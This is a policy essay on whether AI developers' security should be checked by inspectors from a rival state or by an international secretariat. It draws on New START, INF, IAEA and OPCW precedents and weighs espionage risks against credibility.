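# Who should inspect AI developers' security: inspectors from a rival state or an international secretariat

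## What an inspector of an AI developer would see, and who might employ the inspector

On-site inspection is one of the main ways states check that other states keep a treaty. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, American and Russian officials visited each other's bases and counted warheads. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own staff to nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends its staff to chemical plants. No international body or treaty partner inspects AI companies in this way, but researchers have begun to design agreements on AI that would need checking. Such an agreement might include obligations on developer security, meaning the measures an AI company takes to keep its models, methods and computers safe from theft and tampering. The inspectors could be officials of the rival state or staff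 of an international body, and the choice matters because whoever inspects a company's defences also learns about them.

### What could leave with the team

Suppose that the United States and China have signed an agreement of this kind, and a team of six arrives at a frontier AI company, one of the few firms that build the most capable models, to check that outsiders cannot steal its model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. To check this, the inspectors have to learn five things that the company's head of security would worry about revealing: which machines hold the weights, who can log in to them, how the network connects to the outside world, what happens when an alarm goes off, and how the company vets its employees.

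1. The weights themselves. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills about a terabyte. Printed out as text, that would run to more than 300 million pages.
2. Algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished methods for building better models. Some of these fit in a sentence: the order in which the company feeds data to a model, say, or a change to the training procedure that cuts its cost by a third.
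3. The layout and weak points of the defences, such as which supplier's equipment guards the network, which door the night shift props open, or how long anyone takes to answer an alert.
4. The names of people worth recruiting. An inspector who spends a week interviewing staff finds out who holds the keys, and perhaps who feels underpaid or has family abroad.
5. The chance to leave something behind, such as a microphone, a doctored cable or a piece of software that opens a way in later.

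Together, these risks are the visit's counterintelligence exposure, meaning whatever a foreign intelligence service could learn or do because the company let inspectors in.

Inspectors would need equipment to steal the weights or plant a bug, and hosts have long experience guarding against that. Hosts can collect phones at the door, lend the inspectors laptops, keep them away from every socket and sweep the rooms afterwards. But inspectors can memorize methods, weak points and names, and no search at the door will detect that.

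A competent host can most easily keep the weights, which the agreement exists to protect, from the inspectors, who never need to touch them. The host can't hide its defences, because the team is there to inspect them. An escort, the host-state official who accompanies the team, can steer it away from a whiteboard with a training recipe on it but not from the locks.

A rival government might also want information beyond the company's own secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, considers a monitor who checks only whether a training run stays under an agreed size. Even that monitor could find out how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which facilities do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. A government can also store what it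 collects and analyse it later with better AI, so the company has to guess how valuable a dull detail will become, and it will probably guess high.

### Why checking security is unlike counting missiles

New START inspectors who counted the warheads on a missile were checking a number its owner had already declared, so the count told the rival little. Counting AI chips is similar. The chips sit in large buildings that draw a lot of power, and confirming that a site holds the 40,000 chips its owner declared would be little help to someone trying to steal from it.

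An honest report on a company's security may list its weaknesses. Suppose inspectors find that outside contractors can reach the servers holding the model weights through the system that runs the air conditioning. That finding is evidence that the company has broken the agreement, but a thief could also use it to reach the weights until the company fixes the fault. A thorough report will list many smaller faults even if the company meets the standard, because no large company has perfect defences.

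The more thoroughly inspectors test a developer's security, the more they learn about how to steal its model weights. Inspectors can finish counting warheads, but they can become more confident that no route to the weights exists only by trying more routes, as a thief preparing to steal them would.

An undeclared missile threatens the state that sent the inspectors, whereas a security weakness at an AI company first threatens the company and its own country. The inspectors' government may be better placed than anyone to exploit that weakness, and would be strongly tempted to. It could still sincerely want the weakness fixed, because it has its own reasons to fear that a terrorist group or criminal gang will get hold of a rival's best model, and because a limit on what two countries may train is worth less once stolen copies circulate. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the US Treasury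 Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted a protocol to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have described the general form of this problem in their work on why arms control is so rare. In Daley's summary, a state needs enough access to judge whether its adversary complies, but the same access can expose vulnerabilities that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if the least access that would satisfy the inspecting side is no greater than the most access that the inspected side can tolerate. Inspections of missiles in fixed silos meet this condition, but inspections of an AI developer's security may not, since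 many of the facts that reassure the inspector would also help an attacker.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and treats it as the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements it examines. It distinguishes checks that a state can carry out alone, with satellites or spies, from cooperative ones, in which a "Prover" tries to show that it complies and a "Verifier" weighs the evidence. Satellites can't show a company's login rules. Spies might be able to find them out, but the security is there to prevent spying. Checking a rival's security therefore requires cooperation, which brings the tradeoff with it.

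Fear of spying by inspectors has helped sink negotiations before. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the site, and each visit was also a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive checks. Daley notes that they also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, so the case does not show that fear of spying alone was decisive.

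The severity of the trade-off depends on what is being inspected. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another scholar of arms control, compare fixed missiles with biotechnology. A missile silo is easy to recognize and has no other use. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain many commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places large AI training clusters somewhere between the two, because they are large industrial sites that also serve ordinary business, research and the military. Developer security seems closer to the fermenter, because it consists of habits, permissions and software spread throughout a company, and an inspector can hardly examine these without seeing the company's other work.

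Daley also thinks the problem reinforces itself. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive inspection, which revives the fear of spying.

Machines could do some of the checking instead of people. Harack and colleagues conclude that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on computation in data centres within a few years. They would use purpose-built hardware and a jointly checked data centre for calculations that keep each side's data private. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three rely on features built into AI chips or on devices attached to them, and three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and national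 intelligence. The technical layers mostly show what a computer ran. A chip that keeps weights encrypted while it works could also settle part of a security question, but it could not show whether the company checks its cleaners' references or whether anyone reads the alarm logs.

Much of that work would therefore fall to human inspectors, at least at first. Baker and colleagues say that methods based on people need relatively little preparation, whereas many of the technical ones still need to be built or seriously tested. Interviews are among the simplest methods, but they also let an inspector collect names. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without adequate restraint could itself compromise sensitive information. Daley proposes a design property called filterability, which would separate the answer about compliance from everything else an inspector might learn, but concedes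 that its success against a hostile state "remains conjecture".

### Three possible employers

If people must go in, somebody has to employ them, and arms control offers three models.

In the party-on-party model, which New START used, each state sends its own officials to inspect the other. These inspectors are paid by their own government, take orders from it and report to it. The widest version for AI is whole-lab inspection, a 2026 proposal to give US and Chinese inspectors broad read-only access to each other's AI companies.

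The parties can instead create a new body in the treaty itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention created the OPCW, whose inspectors work for the organisation and report to its head. Daley outlines a similar body for AI, a "jointly governed technical secretariat" that would receive narrow records of chip use, compare them with other evidence and ask for a closer look when something seemed wrong.

The parties can also give the job to an existing outside body. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did this when it gave the IAEA, founded in 1957, the task of checking that member states without nuclear weapons did not divert material to make them. AI has no obvious equivalent. Several governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to share research and testing methods. Its mission is research rather than inspection, and, as MacCarthy and Schonander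 point out, it does not include China.

The OPCW and the IAEA both rely on an international secretariat, a permanent staff that works for the organisation and not for a government. Who employs the inspectors determines who instructs them and who reads their reports, but a competent inspector has to see the same things, and will remember them afterwards, whoever the employer is.

Either government would find it hard to recruit suitable inspectors. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on the US-China talks, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. In the United States, the largest group of people who test advanced models works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office with no power to regulate. The National Security Agency has far more influence and knows a great deal about defending networks,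 but its mission also includes attacking them. China splits responsibility among several agencies, including the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. In both countries, the officials best able to judge whether a laboratory could withstand foreign spies may well work for an intelligence service themselves.

### Where the diplomacy stands

No agreement yet calls for such inspections. The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but according to Asia Society it did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The Beijing summit of May 2026 revived the idea. Even talks without inspectors can serve an intelligence purpose. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials recommend them partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

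China and the US held the first meeting of their new AI dialogue in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models as well (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

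The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, where President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both men wanted humans involved in any major military action, and that they would meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). None of the understandings announced so far provides for inspectors.

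Some of the pressure for verification comes from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm Amodo presents its work as an answer to that request. It wants outsiders to check a narrow set of claims while the AI developer withholds its weights and training data. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the government talks well short of verification, limiting them to a regular exchange of technical practice with no bargaining or binding treaty, and would leave red lines until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

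An inspectorate may therefore be years away, but the design work can start sooner. Before states signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the treaty's verification system. Daley cites the group as evidence that technical work can come before political agreement, and argues that the equivalent work for AI cannot take two decades.

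## The case for inspectors sent by the rival state

Designers of an AI inspectorate can draw on a long record of rival states inspecting each other. Soviet and American officers began visiting each other's missile sites in July 1988, without a neutral body overseeing them, and the visits continued until the pandemic of 2020, apart from a gap of about sixteen months around 2010. Both governments let their main adversary onto some of their most secret bases, and after trying mutual inspections they signed two more treaties that provided for them.

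### Why send your own officials

A government will act more readily on a report that a rival is cheating if the report comes from people it has trained and can question afterwards. New START reflected this by requiring every inspector to be a citizen of the country that sent them. A government's own experts can also use what its intelligence services know. Suppose American intelligence has discovered criminals breaking into a particular brand of network switch and has kept the discovery secret. An American inspector in a Shanghai laboratory can look for that switch without telling anyone why, whereas on a mixed team someone would have to explain the search to colleagues from other countries.

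The host also knows that the inspectors work for a rival, so it prepares for spies. Shortly before the first Soviet inspectors arrived in 1988, the new US On-Site Inspection Agency rehearsed a visit at Redstone Arsenal, a missile depot in Alabama, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*. The agency expected hundreds of Soviet inspectors at 26 sites in the United States and Western Europe. Its deputy director for counterintelligence was Ed Curran, a senior FBI agent who appears in Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart*, a memoir by a former Marine who helped him set up the programme. Mock inspections later became a standard part of American training. In *New START Inspection & Escort 101*, a US government briefing, American escorts also plan each visit with the site's staff and hold the visitors to its security rules. Probably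 only files in Moscow could show how much the visitors learned anyway.

Each side sends and receives inspectors, so both have a reason to cooperate. If Russian escorts obstructed an American team, American escorts could do the same to the next Russian one. Both governments did retaliate in kind. When Russia stopped sending data on its forces in 2023, the United States stopped sending its own.

Finally, a two-party arrangement limits how many governments see what inspectors learn. Each New START inspection produced a report in two originals, one for each government, and inspectors could not publish what they had seen without both governments' consent. Many governments would like to know how a leading company trains its models. If only American and Chinese officials inspect, a company in California has to worry about what China learns from the visit, but not about what a dozen other governments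 might learn.

### One inspection under New START

New START let each side inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes two types of inspection. Up to ten a year were Type One, at bases that housed deployed missiles, missile submarines and bombers. Up to eight were Type Two, mostly at storage depots, repair shops, test ranges and other places for weapons that were not deployed. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explained the procedure to the Senate almost hour by hour.

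The Americans gave at least 32 hours' notice before landing, without naming the base. A team of no more than ten flew to one of two agreed airports, where Russian escorts examined its equipment in front of the team to make sure it could be used only for the inspection. The two governments had agreed on a list of permitted models, but the Russians could still challenge a listed instrument if they suspected tampering. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base in writing. Within about another hour, the Russians had to stop moving missiles, and anything large enough to hide one, at that base. They had 24 hours from the naming to get the team there.

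At the base, the escorts had up to an hour for a safety briefing. They gave the team leader a diagram of the site and a written statement of how many warheads were on each missile, and the leader picked one missile to check. Before the inspectors saw its front end, the Russians could cover each warhead to hide its shape, as long as the warheads could still be counted. The inspectors had the right to look at the empty covers first. If the Russians said an object on the missile was not a warhead, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector. They left knowing whether that missile carried the number of warheads the Russians had declared, but not much else about it.

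The Americans could speak to Russian personnel only through the escorts, and they telephoned their embassy on Russian equipment. They could not use cameras, but the Russians took a photograph for them if the escorts couldn't clear up a question. The warhead count had no time limit, but the rest of the inspection had to end within 24 hours. The team leader then wrote a factual report in English and Russian, and both the leader and an escort signed it. The Americans could note anything they found ambiguous, and the Russians could add an explanation.

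The Russians controlled the transport, telephones, cameras and conversation, but the Americans chose which base and which missile to inspect, and they made both choices late. This made cheating risky, because a commander with one overloaded missile couldn't know whether the inspectors would pick it. The Congressional Research Service gives this as the reason a handful of inspections might deter a country from hiding extra warheads.

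Critics thought the Americans had settled for too little. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), published while the Senate was considering the treaty, complained that a host would have 24 hours to prepare a site for inspection, up from nine under the 1991 START treaty. It also pointed out that under START the Russians had sometimes used covers so large that the Americans could not count the warheads beneath them, and that the new treaty set no limit on the covers' size. A cover that protects a host's secrets can also hide a violation, and an AI company that blacked out parts of a document for inspectors would raise the same suspicion.

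### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, also let each side post inspectors outside one of the other's factories for thirteen years. About thirty Americans lived at Votkinsk, a Russian town whose plant had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty permitted. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that the Americans had to make sure nobody was sneaking an SS-20 out inside the similar but slightly larger SS-25. They were supposed to scan departing railcars with a machine called CargoScan. According to The Moscow Times (2015), it ran late because it was complicated and the two sides took so long over the details, and Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty cited the delay as proof that nobody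 could verify such an agreement.

The Soviets had their own post at Magna, Utah, outside a factory that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Time magazine reported that 30 to 40 of them were expected. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* recounts that the first 22 landed on 2 July 1988 under Colonel Anatoly Samarin, who called the welcome from state and city officials a "great ceremony". When a vehicle large enough to carry a Pershing stage left the plant, the inspectors used a tape measure and a measuring rod to check whether the cargo was more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across.

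At Votkinsk, one American inspector recalled, "We could have months go by without inspecting a missile." START kept the post open until 2009, and New START dropped it. For two decades American officials lived beside a plant that made some of Moscow's newest missiles and watched what came out of the gate, and the dullness of the work is evidence for using inspectors from a rival state. Even so, a resident inspector has more time to spy, or to be approached by a recruiter, than one who flies home after two days. The former Marine in Curran's office learned that the travelling teams were outside his remit, and turned his attention to the directorate that ran the permanent posts.

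Hosts gave inspectors more access to weapons that they were about to destroy. Roland Lajoie writes in *The INF Treaty* that his American inspectors had complete access during their preliminary inspection at the Kapustin Yar test site, before the Soviets destroyed a missile there. An AI company is never about to scrap its defences, so it doesn't have this reason to give inspectors more access.

### Whole-lab inspection

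The fullest proposal to send rival-state inspectors into AI companies is *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), by Choussat and Khoja, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Their inspectors would verify a slowdown in AI development rather than developers' security. Choussat and Khoja reject the view that such a deal must wait years for monitoring hardware that no government can fool and that leaks no trade secrets, because they think people could verify the slowdown now.

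American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside staff at AI companies in each other's countries, examine the hardware and question employees. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing. Choussat and Khoja compare this to what a company's chief information security officer can see. Most companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments, so Choussat and Khoja think giving inspectors this access would mostly mean granting permissions. No team could read it all, so inspectors might use the company's own AI agents, or outside ones they trusted, to look for violations. They could then pick out the jobs using the most computing power and check whether any broke a ban on, for instance, AI systems designing their successors unsupervised.

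Read-only access makes it harder for inspectors to sabotage anything through the company's systems, but it does little to protect secrets, because a spy only needs to read them.

Choussat and Khoja present missile inspections as their precedent. They argue that if Americans and Russians could count warheads in each other's countries, inspectors can check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. But their proposal lacks most of the rules that made the missile visits tolerable.

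| | New START | Whole-lab inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors check | Numbers that the host has declared | Whether research and training stay within agreed limits |
| What they may look at | One chosen missile and the declared items at one site | Messages, work logs, code, compute records and the premises |
| Whom they may question | Escorts | Employees |
| What the host may hide | The shape of the warheads, but not their number | No exceptions named |
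| How long they stay | 24 hours, plus the time it takes to count warheads | Continuing presence, no limit named |

### If spies can already get in

Choussat and Khoja accept that their inspectors would see trade secrets, but argue that those secrets are already leaking. Engineers move between laboratories, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company's Slack. Even if a company closed those gaps, a foreign state could still bribe or threaten its staff, break in through networking software or hide spyware in hardware on its way to the data centre. If one country raced ahead, its rival would soon catch up on methods anyway. On this view, inspection makes each side give up secrets it was going to lose, and lets each learn whether the other is keeping the agreement.

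The claim that secrets are already "easy to steal" has some merit for algorithmic secrets. Any engineer who changes jobs can take along a training technique that fits in a sentence, and a company can delay that but hardly prevent it. But Choussat and Khoja give no figures for how much has leaked, how quickly, or how often foreign states have succeeded, and "easy to steal" could describe anything from a rumour to a complete copy of the code. The difference matters because a spy usually gets fragments, often late, and has to wonder whether the company planted them. An inspector could read the current code without risking arrest, along with the messages in which engineers discuss what they tried and why it failed. A rival that knew which experiments to skip could save a lot of money.

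The loss would also be unequal, because the company that is ahead gives away more than it learns, whichever country it is in. Supporters of whole-lab inspection can fairly reply that a lead is worth less once both sides have agreed to slow down, but that holds only if the slowdown lasts. If it collapses after two years, the follower keeps what it learned.

The argument is much weaker for an agreement on developer security, which whole-lab inspection was never meant to check. Such an agreement is worth having because developers' secrets are easy to steal, and it succeeds when they become hard to steal. In the first month, Chinese inspectors at a badly defended American company might see little that Chinese intelligence doesn't already have. But if the company then spends two years fixing its defences, the inspectors become the easiest way to get its secrets out, so each visit becomes riskier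 as the agreement succeeds. The leaks that Choussat and Khoja describe are also mainly leaks of research. Engineers don't publish papers about security weaknesses, such as an alarm that nobody answers at night, and most engineers who leave never knew about them.

This suggests that broad access could be useful early on, while defences are poor and there is less to lose. Choussat and Khoja expect a slowdown to buy time for better verification technology. The two governments could agree in advance to show inspectors less as that technology arrives and the companies become harder to steal from.

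### Borrowing New START's limits

Even with that concession, a company's code and messages would expose far more than a row of covered warheads did. Supporters of rival-state inspectors could respond by copying New START's inspection limits too. A company would declare which machines hold its model weights, who can log in to them and what rules govern each login. The inspectors would pick a machine and an employee's account at short notice, and company staff would show them those records on the company's own screen with everything else blacked out. The inspectors would bring no devices, speak only to escorts and see almost no code.

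This version loses the ability to find what nobody declared. New START inspectors had some of that ability because missiles are large. The treaty set minimum dimensions, and inspectors could ignore any crate or shed too small to hold one. No such rule could work for model weights, since a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive and a thief could get in with a forgotten password. Inspectors who check only declared machines and accounts can show that the company follows its own rules there, which has some value, but they can't show that a thief would fail.

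Rival-state inspectors report to the government that would gain most from breaking in. Supporters of this approach can answer that the same government has the strongest reason to look hard, and that its experts know better than anyone what a skilled attacker would try. Both points also hold for missile inspections, but a missile inspector had every reason to report an extra warhead. A Chinese inspector who finds an unguarded route to an American model may serve his government better by leaving it out of the signed report and describing it in Beijing. The company would then have a clean report while its rival knew about the route. The company couldn't check the inspector's notes, at least under rules like New START's, which protected inspectors' papers.

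The threat of retaliating in kind deters less in AI inspections than it did at missile bases, because it works against abuses the other side can see, such as a late bus or a refused photograph. A break-in that exploits a weakness an inspector memorized months earlier looks like any other, and the victim may never connect it to the inspection. A careful host can protect itself better by fixing every weakness the visitors could have seen, whether or not they reported it. Escorts can help by writing down what held the visitors' attention. A company that did this after every visit would get some benefit even from a dishonest inspector, though it would have to fix the weaknesses before the inspector's colleagues at home could exploit them.

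### When relations sour

The last New START inspection took place nearly six years before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Washington and Moscow agreed to stop inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the second half of 2022 the United States tried to restart them and Russia refused, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security nonprofit. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* lists his conditions for returning, which were that the United States end that support and that arms control talks include France and Britain. Neither condition had anything to do with how inspectors behaved.

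Nothing has replaced the treaty. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two countries negotiated a new one, but President Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). When Fox News asked Trump before the meeting whether he would insist on nuclear inspections, he gave no clear answer and spoke of his great relationships with both countries, according to Kommersant's *Трамп допустил проведение ядерных инспекций в России, Китае и США* (2026).

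An inspection deal between Washington and Beijing would have the same weakness. The two governments last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Inspections of AI companies could easily stop for the same reason. The Federation of American Scientists calls it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will be working on one another's territory any time soon.

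Defenders of the model can point out that it has survived worse than a dispute over arms sales. Choussat and Khoja note that American and Russian inspectors kept visiting each other's bases through the collapse of the Soviet Union. The limits on warheads also held up fairly well after the visits stopped. In its reports after the suspension, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty's limits, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. American officials could judge this from satellites and other remote sources.

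Developer security has no such fallback. One of the Federation's researchers has proposed a future nuclear agreement in which states would count each other's launchers and bombers by remote sensing, without visits, but satellites can't show whether a company vets its contractors. If China shut its laboratories to American inspectors, the United States would again have to rely on its spies.

Under Choussat and Khoja's plan, if one side revoked access, the other could still slow its rival's AI development through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or subtle cyberattacks on training runs. A government whose inspectors had spent the previous year inside the rival's companies would know where to aim those attacks. A host that ended the visits would therefore have to quickly change whatever the inspectors had seen, starting with the logins and alarms.

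## The case for an international secretariat

Inspectors from an international secretariat would answer to a treaty body rather than a rival government. The United States and China could each learn whether the other's developers were protecting their models, without either country sending officials into the other's laboratories.

Governments should also find it harder to dismiss accusations from an international secretariat. If American inspectors announced that a company in Hangzhou had left its model weights exposed, Beijing could call the accusation a pretext for new export controls. That claim would be harder to make against a secretariat team led by a Finn and a Brazilian who had criticised a company in California the month before.

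A secretariat also reduces the number of visits when more than two countries are involved. If ten countries had frontier AI companies and each wanted to inspect the other nine, they would have to arrange ninety sets of visits, and a company in California could host nine foreign delegations. A secretariat would need only ten sets, and the company would host one team. An agreement between only the United States and China would require two sets of visits either way.

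### Whom the inspectors answer to

The IAEA's founders wrote the staff's independence into its Statute. A Board of Governors drawn from member states appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the full membership, and the Director General appoints the staff. Under Article VII, staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency" and may not disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. Member states promise not to try to influence them. On taking office, the Director General swears not to accept instructions from any government.

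IAEA inspectors may not take instructions from their governments, whereas an American New START inspector was required to follow instructions from Washington. The IAEA's rule can't stop a government from privately pressuring one of its citizens, but it makes the pressure a breach of the Statute. It also gives an inspector who wants to refuse a reason to do so and a boss to report the pressure to.

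The OPCW works in much the same way. Its Director-General hires the inspectors, putting competence and integrity first and then recruiting as widely as possible across the world. When OPCW members adopted the budget for 2026 and 2027, they urged the Director-General to keep paying attention to geographical balance (OPCW, 2025), and the IAEA's members have pressed for more applicants from under-represented countries. An AI secretariat that hired on these terms would probably employ Chinese and American citizens. The rival's officials would stay out of the building, but its nationals might still inspect unless the host used its right to refuse them.

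The IAEA and the OPCW both have small inspectorates. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, and published counts of its inspectors range from around 275, in an IAEA brochure, to about 350 in heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* and 385, from some 80 countries, in an older IAEA article. According to that article, the agency hires 15 to 25 inspectors a year from about 250 applicants, trains them for five or six months and usually sends them out with an experienced colleague at first. It also moves them between divisions, partly to keep them impartial, according to an IAEA vacancy notice. The OPCW has about a hundred inspectors. Its 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and its members approved 210 inspections of the chemical industry for the year.

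Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, so a hundred inspectors could spend weeks at each one every year. That time would help them understand each company's defences, but they would also leave with more information.

### Cameras between visits

A state declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and where, and the agency compares the declaration with its own measurements and with outside evidence such as satellite images. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, credits the system's success to this cross-checking. The agency keeps its inspectors' visits short partly by leaving equipment behind. A camera can monitor a pool of spent fuel all year, and a broken seal shows that someone has opened a container. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications on the ground in 191 states, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance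 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Inspecting a power plant usually takes four to ten hours. A full stocktaking at a large facility can take ten people two weeks. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,300 sites in 2023, or about eleven days per site.

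An AI secretariat could copy some of the IAEA's methods. It could seal the cabinets that hold a company's model weights, put a camera on the door and fit a meter to the cable that carries data out. Inspectors could then detect an unexplained terabyte leaving the building without reading the company's messages. They would still have to visit to check things like staff vetting, and the secretariat would need to make sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains that the agency pays for inspections from its regular budget but depends heavily on outside help to develop new tools. China, Russia and the United States all run support programmes for it. If an AI secretariat relied on similar help, an American company would want to know who had built the meter.

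The OPCW is a better precedent than the IAEA for inspecting AI developers. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, but its inspectors have the least access to the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, the countries that matter most here. Those five open only selected facilities, and do so voluntarily. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds the United States and China on the same terms as every other member, and OPCW inspectors visit private chemical plants that, like AI developers, have trade secrets.

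Even the OPCW has never used its strongest power, the challenge inspection, which lets a member demand a visit at short notice to a place it suspects. No state has asked for one since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead requested specially arranged missions, for instance to Syria, Ukraine and Britain. Nobody therefore knows how a great power would treat international inspectors who arrived at a sensitive site on a rival's accusation.

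### What the treaty record can show

Two teams at a research event in April 2026 looked at how often states have chosen each kind of inspector. Both used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which lists 99 mechanisms for verifying arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*) count 33 treaties behind those mechanisms, while Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (*Who Watches?*) count 31 agreements. The difference doesn't affect their percentages, which both calculate from the 99 mechanisms.

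| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 58 of 61 (95%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| An international body | 3 of 61 (5%) | 18 of 38 (47%) |

Of the 18 multilateral mechanisms run by an international body, ten used a body that the treaty had created and eight used an existing one. International bodies ran only 21 of the 99 mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges. They were also eight or nine times as likely as national inspectors to use remote monitoring. Chennery and colleagues add that international inspectors tended to get access to wider areas, while national ones looked more closely at individual items.

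Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral arrangements, in which governments oversee AI laboratories, while preparing for an international body. For an agreement between only the United States and China, the historical pattern clearly favours inspectors from the rival state.

But these counts are poor evidence about espionage. The database describes how agreements arranged inspection, and a government that learned something valuable from an inspector would not have recorded it there. A right that nobody ever used, like the OPCW's challenge inspection, counts as much as one that inspectors used every month. States also didn't choose between the two kinds of inspection at random. Two governments can swap inspectors without setting up an organisation, but a hundred governments could hardly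 do so, and that alone might explain most of the table. Many of the bilateral treaties also covered missiles and bombers, which the owner could show without revealing much. Even with a list of spies caught on both kinds of team, it would be hard to tell whether any difference came from who employed the inspectors or from what they inspected.

### Are the findings harder to dismiss?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The IAEA's work in Iran severely tested this. Brundage wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* while the country was being bombed, and observes that nobody really doubted the agency's main conclusions about Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel did disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, but that is much harder for inspectors to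 establish than how much uranium it has enriched.

Governments still attack the reports they dislike. In June 2026 China, Iran and Russia told the IAEA's board that the Director General's reporting on certain UN resolutions was "politically driven", in a joint statement that Iran Watch (2026) reproduces. Russia then praised him, in a statement also published by Iran Watch, for trying to give "an objective assessment" in another report, which it read as blaming American and Israeli attacks for the state of safeguards in Iran. The three governments' legal complaint, however, was that the resolutions had expired and the Director General should therefore not report on them, which is a narrower objection than accusing his inspectors of inventing evidence.

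The inspectors' credibility would matter because foreign governments couldn't check a reported weakness themselves. The company's engineers could find out within a day whether it was real, but other governments would have to decide whether to believe the inspectors or the company's denial. A Chinese report about an American company would persuade few people in London, whereas a secretariat's report might be believed.

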